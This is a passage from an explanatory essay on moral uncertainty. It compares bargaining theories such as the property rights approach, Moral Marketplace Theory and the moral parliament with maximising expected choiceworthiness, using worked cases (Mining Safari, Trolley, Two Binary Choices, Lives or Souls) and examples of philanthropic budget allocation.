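If Jane instead has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the disagreement scores become 2 and −2, and the formula gives about 12% of her savings to fertility and 88% to nets. The fertility share rises steadily from zero at 54.5% credence to 100% at full credence. On a common scale, MEC would give everything to nets up to 65% credence and everything to fertility above it. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the choice between the symmetric and the weighted formula unimportant for their purposes, but it affects the amounts. The weighted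 formula, which adds the credences as exponents, would raise the fertility share in the 60% case from 12% to 17% because it counts credence twice.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also like the formula because, other things equal, it favours equal gains. It ranks a deal that gives two agents 4 each above one that gives them 2 and 6, since 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. This is strange praise, because MMT is supposed to work without comparing one theory's units with another's. Someone who measured the second theory in units three times as large would describe the same two deals as 4 and 1.33 against 2 and 2. The formula would still rank the first deal higher, although it now looks like the unequal one, because moving from the second deal to the first doubles one agent's gain and reduces the other's by only a third.

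### Flooded mines

The Mining Safari case applies MMT to an indivisible choice. A flood has trapped ten giraffes in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B. You can block either shaft, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others. If you partly block both, debris kills all the animals, and if you leave both alone, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. You have 50% credence in Peter Singer's view that all these animals have equal moral status, and 50% in Shelly Kagan's view that status comes in degrees. On the example's version of Kagan's view, saving a canary is worth a quarter as much as saving a giraffe. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the following scores:

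| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, Proportionality would require you to divide your bricks between the shafts, which would kill everything. MMT instead gives each agent, in effect, a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of deciding. Without a contract, Singer's agent would block B if she won, and Kagan's agent would block A. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that the agents value this draw at its average score, which is 15 for Singer's agent and 7.5 for Kagan's. If the agents agree to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get 16 and 8. Both prefer this contract, which is also the Nash solution, so under MMT you should block neither shaft.

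The third row of the table should value six giraffes and twelve canaries at 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, not 16 and 8. The correction makes the contract more attractive and leaves MMT's answer unchanged, but it changes MEC's answer if a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views. Blocking B then has an average score of 12.5, which is higher than the printed average of 12 for blocking neither shaft but lower than the corrected average of 13.5. MEC would therefore recommend blocking B, which drowns the giraffes, on the printed figures, but it agrees with MMT's compromise of blocking neither shaft on the corrected ones.

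### A 10% chance of killing a man

Contracts do not help in Trolley. A runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers, and you can stop it only by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path, which will kill him. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90% in a theory on which pushing him violates his rights. One agent wants the probability of pushing to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so no contract would benefit both. The draw goes ahead, with a 10% chance that you kill George.

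Many people will find it hard to accept settling such choices by lottery. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had already objected to randomised verdicts in their work on the moral parliament, and Kaczmarek and colleagues expect the same complaint here. The complaint is that what you may do should not depend on a random number, and it seems implausible that killing George becomes appropriate because a ticket with a 10% chance won. Kaczmarek and colleagues are themselves divided, with one finding randomising in Trolley plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive".

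Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a second version of MMT. The agents bargain as if the lottery were real, but the decision maker then takes the action the lottery was most likely to produce. In Mining Safari she follows the contract as before, and in Trolley she leaves George alone. If several actions tie for most likely, she may take any of them. They argue that this change is not arbitrary, because a theory of this kind is meant to recommend a definite action, which a lottery does not do. They do not choose between the two versions.

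The second version avoids the killing but loses much of the Lottery Rule's appeal. When the agents have no deal to make, it is the same as My Favourite Option, and a theory with 49% credence can lose every such choice. It also no longer gives proportional shares. If J applied it separately to each of a hundred indivisible grants, all hundred would go to global health, whereas a hundred lottery draws would give it about sixty. Kaczmarek and colleagues could reply that J should treat the grants as one nearly divisible fund, but then the result would depend on how she groups her decisions.

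Grouping matters in Trolley too, because the agents can trade if the model covers both whether to push George and how to spend the decision maker's money. Suppose the theory that favours pushing is utilitarian, and that $5,000 given to charity saves a life. The utilitarian agent's ticket gives her a 10% chance of saving one life on balance, so she would sell it for anything over $500 in extra donations. The other agent owns 90% of the decision maker's money and would presumably pay. George would then be safe without any amendment to the Lottery Rule.

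### Votes and property

The idea of bargaining between moral theories is older than both PRT and MMT. Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

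Under ordinary plurality voting, a theory with 51% credence could win every vote. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting. Delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions even to a small minority, since every vote for an option the majority dislikes makes that option more likely to win. To avoid choosing an option that almost no delegate supports, Newberry and Ord add that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes should actually win. The second version of MMT uses the same device.

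In an indivisible choice, then, holding 10% of the votes is much like holding a 10% ticket. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and note that Newberry and Ord do not specify a formal model of the bargaining. The lack of one matters in Newberry and Ord's own example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and has credence in four theories:

- 40% in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare
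- 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams
- 10% in one that counts all animals
- 20% in a theory that forbids eating pork

Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the curry would give her the least pleasure, so the theory that counts only human welfare ranks it last. Because dinner is the only motion, that theory's forty delegates can't get anything on another motion in return for supporting the curry, and they have no other reason to vote for it.

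Newberry and Ord also credit the parliament with finding compromises that MEC would miss. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. MEC never selects the third option, whatever the credences, because one of the others always has a higher average. But delegates who expect a lottery also have little reason to select it. With equal credences, a draw between the first two options is worth 5.5 on each theory, so delegates who value gambles at their average would turn down the third option's certain 5, as would MMT's agents. A compromise has to score higher than the draw to be chosen, as leaving both shafts alone does in Mining Safari.

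Voting and property rights give different results when the resource is divisible. Delegates own none of the money individually and vote on what the person does with all of it, so a majority can spend the minority's share. In Distribution, if both theories value money linearly, no split is better for both sides than the lottery, and the delegates may as well vote for their favourite charities. Health then wins by 60 votes to 40 and receives the whole donation. Under PRT and MMT, the future agent keeps 40% of the money unless she chooses to trade it away.

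Ownership also has the drawback that an agent whose theory has 5% credence may use her share for something every other theory condemns, and the others must offer her something in return for stopping. In Risk, for example, agent 1 had to spend all her present units on agent 2's favourite good, and in return agent 2 agreed only to roughly halve her possible later purchase of a good that is terrible according to theory 1. A parliament that decides by plurality can vote such a purchase down. Which arrangement seems fairer depends on whether one worries more about majorities taking everything or about agents of fringe theories demanding concessions.

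Under the parliament, the appropriate choices between pairs of options can also form a cycle, a problem well known to voting theorists. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this cyclicity a major theoretical defect. The second version of MMT has the same defect. With only two options available, the agents have no deal to make, and the option that two-thirds of the tickets favour is more likely to win.

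A similar choice between voting, averaging and bargaining arises when an AI system serves people who disagree about values. Some researchers propose that the system should follow the verdicts of a moral parliament representing those people's views, and others that it should maximise expected choiceworthiness across them. Lloyd's *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (2024) argues that both proposals can miss attractive compromises, and defends a target based on bargaining instead. For example, if 60% of a population were total utilitarians and 40% were anti-natalists, a simple majority vote would fund only the fertility programme, even though both groups value bed nets. The analogy with one person's moral uncertainty is imperfect, because real people have existing rights and can walk away from negotiations, so the disagreement point need not be a modelling choice.

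### One decision or two?

Trolley showed that a bargain can depend on which decisions the agents negotiate over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used a case called Two Binary Choices to make this an objection to bargaining theories in general. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. On utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense theory, killing is much worse and helping homeless people is slightly better. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

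| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the two sides have nothing to trade within either decision, and the Nash approach recommends a fair coin toss for each, which gives an average score of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, each side can concede the issue that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. Under the second version of MMT, treating the decisions separately produces two ties, so any of the four combinations is permissible, including killing the one and helping the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

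Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can plan their whole life as one decision, and they think that any smaller grouping is arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem here because each theory's total score is the sum of its scores for the two issues. The larger difference in scores on each issue determines the choice, so Jenny reaches the same compromise whether she considers the issues together or separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the problem affects a version of MEC that first rescales the theories' scores to make them comparable.

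PRT models a whole life, so it covers both of Jenny's decisions even if she thinks about them on different days. Lloyd says that this broader scope avoids the problem. However, it requires a calculation that no one could carry out, since the agents must bargain over everything the decision maker might later face. He replies that rival theories are complicated too, and he leaves it to future research to find a procedure that approximates PRT. Newberry and Ord describe the same trade-off for the parliament. Taking decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series, while a single decision about everything offers little practical guidance. They advise using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options.

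Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a principle for choosing the grouping, called decisionism, that builds on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Under decisionism, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so MMT should treat them as options in a single choice, and only the compromise is permissible. The model stays manageable because no one can decide now on every action for the rest of her life.

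This is less arbitrary than picking a grouping by hand, but it makes the appropriate choice depend on a person's ability to plan. Someone who can settle only one matter at a time may toss coins where Jenny must compromise, even if both have the same credences and face the same two decisions.

Another difficulty arises when the decisions come a year apart. Suppose Jenny adopts the compromise and lets the two die. When she later donates, she must choose between helping homeless people and funding the extinction work. Kaczmarek and colleagues give no rule for carrying the earlier bargain forward, and if Jenny applies MMT afresh, the two options tie. She may then help the homeless, for a final score of −10 on total utilitarianism and 10 on the common-sense theory. The utilitarian agent would have conceded the first choice and received nothing in return. Under PRT, that agent could still claim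 the donation, because the model that governs the second choice includes the first.

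## Dividing money and careers among causes

Suppose a donor has $1 million to give away. She has 10% credence in a theory on which protecting the long-term future comes first, and 90% in a theory on which relieving poverty today comes first. Suppose too that the theories share a scale. A dollar for the future scores 1,000 on the first theory and zero on the second, while a dollar for poverty relief scores zero on the first and 1 on the second. The expected score is then 100 for a dollar given to the future and 0.9 for a dollar given to poverty relief, so under MEC she gives the whole million to the future. She would do the same with any credence in the first theory above about 0.1%.

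As in Distribution, the agents have nothing to trade, so PRT allocates $100,000 to the future and $900,000 to poverty relief. By MEC's measure, this split achieves only 11% of what the donor could have.

Plant argued in 2022 that the choice between bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) matters a great deal in practice. In his example, Poverty or Robots, someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, on which reducing existential risks such as unsafe AI does hundreds of times as much good per dollar as relieving poverty. They have 40% credence in a person-affecting view, on which morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people, so poverty comes first. Bargaining splits the money 60/40. MEC puts all of it into reducing existential risk, and Plant says it would do so even at 1% credence in total utilitarianism. This holds if poverty relief is worth the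 same on both theories and existential-risk work is worth nothing on the person-affecting view.

MEC therefore pushes almost everyone towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the moral priority, even if they strongly doubt that merely possible people matter. Under bargaining, those doubts reduce the share of their resources that goes to the long-term future. But anyone with some credence in a longtermist theory must still give it something, which Plant thinks longtermists may count as a partial victory.

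### Lives and souls

A rule is fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a modest benefit that is certain. Plant, and later Kaczmarek and colleagues, use a case called Lives or Souls to argue that MEC is fanatical. You are about to save a child's life by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. You then see evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a religion according to which converts escape eternal damnation. You think that religion is almost certainly false, but if it is true, saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life.

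Plant considers a similar choice in which you have a one-in-a-million credence in the religion and a soul is worth a billion lives if the religion is true. The expected value of a conversion is then 1,000 lives, so MEC recommends it. If your donation is $5,000, PRT and MMT give the religion's agent half a cent. Raising the stakes does not help her, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by the same number leaves the Nash solution unchanged, as Kaczmarek and colleagues stress.

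Plant reports a reply from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend MEC by pointing out that expected utility theory is just as fanatical about ordinary risks, so anyone who accepts it there should accept MEC too. Plant responds by comparing two alternatives to saving a life for certain. One is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, and the other is making the conversion. He thinks the gamble is reasonable and the conversion is a mistake, because a billion lives would certainly have value if you saved them, while the conversion very probably has none.

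Ownership limits what one moral theory can take from another, but it does not prevent fanaticism within a theory's own share. Whether unbelievers go to hell is a factual question rather than a moral one, and theory-agents share the decision maker's evidence about it. If that evidence leaves a one-in-a-million chance that hell exists, a utilitarian agent who maximizes expected value will give her whole share to the Against Hell Foundation. Likewise, a total utilitarian agent may spend everything she owns on the long-term future even if the work will probably achieve nothing.

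Stakes also seem to matter in everyday cases. In Plant's Meat or Salad, you have 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible, and you would prefer the meat. The salad seems the right choice. Plant concedes that splitting the plate or holding a lottery would underweight the stakes, so he suggests a deal over time, such as eating the salad now and doing more charity work later. But the donor with $1 million faces a single choice, and the long-term agent has nothing to offer for a larger share. One commenter on Lloyd's forum post thought that resources should be able to move from one theory to another without a trade when enough is at stake on the second. PRT's agents never give up resources this way, because each is certain that her own theory is true.

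### Can anyone compare the stakes?

Lloyd raises a version of this objection himself. He considers a hundredfold amplification of a theory, which ranks every option in the same way but makes each difference in choiceworthiness 100 times as large. If a person moves credence from the original theory to the amplified one, MEC's recommendations will match that theory's far more often, but PRT's will not change. Lloyd's preferred reply is that intertheoretic comparisons are impossible, so there is no real difference for PRT to take into account.

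Lloyd's evidence comes from comparing total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average happiness. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halved. If each person starts with one unit of happiness, the total rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. If both kinds of unit count equally, 12 billion times as much is at stake on the total theory, which seems absurd. Counting each unit of average happiness as 12 billion units of total happiness would make the stakes equal, but Lloyd says any such rate causes the reverse problem in other cases, such as when adding a billion people lowers average happiness by 0.1%.

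The arithmetic does not support Lloyd's example. Starting from 6 billion people, the total rises by 993 million units, while the fall in the average counts as 12 million. The total theory still has about 83 times as much at stake, so the problem has not reversed. He is right that no single rate equalises the stakes in both cases, but it is not obvious that they should be equal, because nearly a billion extra happy lives is a large gain on the total theory and a 0.1% fall is a small loss on the average theory. Even if these two theories cannot be compared, other pairs might be.

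MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare two utilitarian theories that agree about every choice that affects only humans but differ on whether animals count. They conclude that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd replies that the theories disagree about humans too, since only the theory that doesn't count animals always forbids treating a human badly to benefit them. He argues that one could just as well say human welfare matters more on that theory, where it does not compete with animal welfare.

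Under the property rights approach, uncertainty about facts can lead to a different division of money than uncertainty about morality. Consider a donor who is certain that all suffering counts but thinks there is only a 10% chance that hens can suffer. If they can, a dollar does 50 times as much good for hens as for people, and she would not think a human life was worth any less. She has only one moral theory, so she follows it, and if it values gambles at their average, she gives everything to hens. A second donor knows that hens suffer but has only 10% credence that their suffering matters. Under the property rights approach, she gives 10% of her money to hens.

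Lloyd can reply that only the first person has a single theory to provide a common scale. But the two doubts are so similar that treating them this differently requires a strong case against comparing theories, and Lloyd admits that he has no conclusive argument. He also mentions future research on a version of PRT that would take account of comparisons where they exist.

### A theory with nothing to lose

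Moral uncertainty also affects how much to give. In a case called Nets or Wheels, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on saving a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense theory on which donating is optional, but has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. MEC favors giving everything, because donating is certainly permissible and may be required. Under MMT, Singer's agent donates her share, while the common-sense agent is indifferent between donating and buying the car. If George has 10% credence in Singer's view, he only has to give 10%.

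Many people will welcome this result, but it conflicts with Pareto optimality, one of the axioms Kaczmarek and colleagues use to defend the Nash formula. The common-sense agent gains nothing from any plan, so every plan scores zero in the formula and they all tie. But donating everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other, so buying the car is not Pareto optimal. Lloyd's foie gras example has the same structure. If an indifferent agent may buy the car, she may also order the foie gras, which seemed inappropriate because the tofu was safe on both views.

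### Working hours for donations

Lloyd's Double Distribution example adds a choice of career to the donor's problem. Kathleen is unsure whether to prioritize global health or future generations. Each theory-agent owns a share of her working hours and of her spare savings. The theory that prioritizes future generations holds that the world most needs people like Kathleen to do climate research, while the theory that prioritizes global health holds that it most needs donations. The agent for future generations can therefore give the health agent money in exchange for working hours.

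Lloyd uses symbols here, but figures are easier to follow. Suppose Kathleen has 50% credence in each theory, 80,000 working hours and $200,000 to spare. Climate research pays $25 an hour and software development pays $75. Without a trade, she spends half her career in each job and gives $3.1 million to health charities and $1.1 million to climate charities.

Now suppose that, on the future theory, an hour of Kathleen's climate research does as much good as a $110 donation. The future agent would rather buy hours than donate. Both agents would accept any plan that puts between 50,000 and 62,000 hours into research and gives all the money to health. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, so Kathleen spends 56,000 hours on climate research and 24,000 on software, and gives $3.4 million to health. The appropriate plan gives 70% of her career to one theory and all her donations to the other, even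 though her credence is split equally between them.

The plan changes if climate research must be a full-time career. The future agent would then have to buy all 40,000 of the health agent's hours. She could offer at most $2.1 million, her savings plus a lifetime of research pay, while the health agent could earn $3 million by keeping the hours. So Kathleen works full-time in software and gives $3.1 million to each cause. Lloyd also notes that two half-careers usually achieve less than one whole career, which favours specialising. Plant expects a student choosing between AI safety research and international development to reach a similar bargain, perhaps specialising in one and donating more to the other.

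### Paying a theory to stop

Trade becomes less attractive when one theory's favourite project is harmful according to another. A commenter on Lloyd's forum post asked whether the first theory's agent should compensate the second's. Lloyd replied by citing the Coase theorem, the economic result that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever holds the rights at the start. If the second agent will pay the first to stop, the first gives up that payment by carrying on, so she has a reason to take the harm into account.

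The commenter objected that this puts the whole cost on the victim, as if the public had to pay factories not to pollute. The victim may also be unable to afford the payment. Worse, the arrangement seems to invite extortion, since an agent could threaten to start a project she hardly wants just to get paid for dropping it.

MMT rules out empty threats, because its disagreement point is what each agent would do if she followed her own theory. But an agent can still gain a large share of the budget from a weak preference. Suppose the first agent, with 10% credence, owns $100,000 of a $1 million budget and slightly prefers project X to project Y, so she values $100,000 for X as much as $101,000 for Y. The second agent does not care about Y, but thinks that each dollar spent on X undoes five dollars of her own giving. The second agent would pay up to $500,000 to prevent X, and the first would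 accept anything over $1,000. Under both Position Maximin and the Nash formula, the payment is the midpoint, $250,500. The first agent then has $350,500 to spend on Y, more than a third of the budget.

The commenter suggested that the payment should not be much more than the first agent's own loss, about $1,000 here. Alternatively, the agent who does the harm could have to pay for it. But the commenter recognised that an agent who considered everyone else's favourite projects harmful could then collect money from all the other agents.

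### What funders do

The best-known example of dividing money in this way is worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the main funder for the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described the policy as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the policy appears to use Proportionality, though they call its stated rationale "somewhat imprecise".

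The match is only partial. "Significant" need not mean proportional to credence, and a worldview in this sense includes factual opinions as well as moral ones. Under PRT, a funder would not divide money over a purely factual disagreement. A funder can also have reasons to diversify that do not depend on moral uncertainty. As Plant notes, a total utilitarian who thought the first dollars for AI safety did far more good than later ones might fund AI safety first and then switch to poverty relief.

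Another commenter on Lloyd's post thought that a donor's split should depend on what everyone else funds. If her community already spends heavily on the long-term future, perhaps she should spend nothing on it. Lloyd was unsure how to answer. Under PRT, the future agent would take other donors into account when choosing projects, but she would keep her share even if her cause were already well funded. A third participant defended letting her keep it, arguing that any target for the overall split requires an arbitrary choice of whose spending to count, whether that of the donor's community, the whole world or even past generations. The objection is stronger for a donor who wants the world's spending to reflect her credences than for one who only wants to divide her own money fairly.

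Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets donors compare rules for dividing a budget. The user chooses worldviews and gives each a number of delegates. Each worldview has numerical weights for considerations such as the welfare of fish or of people not yet born, and each project has estimates of its beneficiaries, size and risk. The tool combines these into a score for each project on each worldview, then applies the rule the user selects.

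One of these rules is called Moral Marketplace, but it is simpler than Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT). Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, describe the rule as giving each worldview a proportional share of the budget to spend as it likes, without bargaining, which is the same as Proportionality. A separate option, Nash Bargaining, is closer to MMT because it starts from these shares and allows moves to allocations that the worldviews favour more.

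In one example, six equally represented worldviews divide a COVID-19 grant among five projects. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives everything to research on a new vaccine, because two of the worldviews score it very highly. Under Moral Marketplace, each worldview controls a sixth of the money, so at least a sixth goes to antiviral drugs, the favourite of a worldview that prioritizes people in immediate danger, and at least a sixth goes to vaccination outreach, the libertarian favourite. Enforcing mask mandates receives nothing.

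Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, using a 2019 survey of its members' moral views. The model divided money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Under MEC, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI work. Moral Marketplace and Nash Bargaining spread it most widely. This general pattern held whether or not the projects had diminishing returns.

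The choice of rule matters less when worldviews nearly agree. In another example from Rethink Priorities, half the delegates used the moral weights of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the other half also counted farmed animals. MEC and Moral Marketplace divided the money similarly among four global health charities. The same two charities scored highest under both worldviews, with scores of similar size.

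The tool also helps to show that bargaining can respond to the size of a single project's effects. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of existential threats, did badly under both MEC and Nash Bargaining until Rethink Priorities made its effects ten times as large. Both rules then favoured it. Unlike rescaling a whole theory, making one project ten times as effective can change what an agent wants to fund.

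In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), who runs the organisation behind the tool, kept one set of moral and factual assumptions and varied only the rule. Depending on the rule, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks. He considers the evidence for every rule weak, so he thinks nobody should be confident that any one cause is best.

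He takes this as some support for diversifying, but does not work out the argument in detail. A funder who divided her budget among the rules according to her credence in each would face the regress again, because she would be applying Proportionality to the rules themselves.
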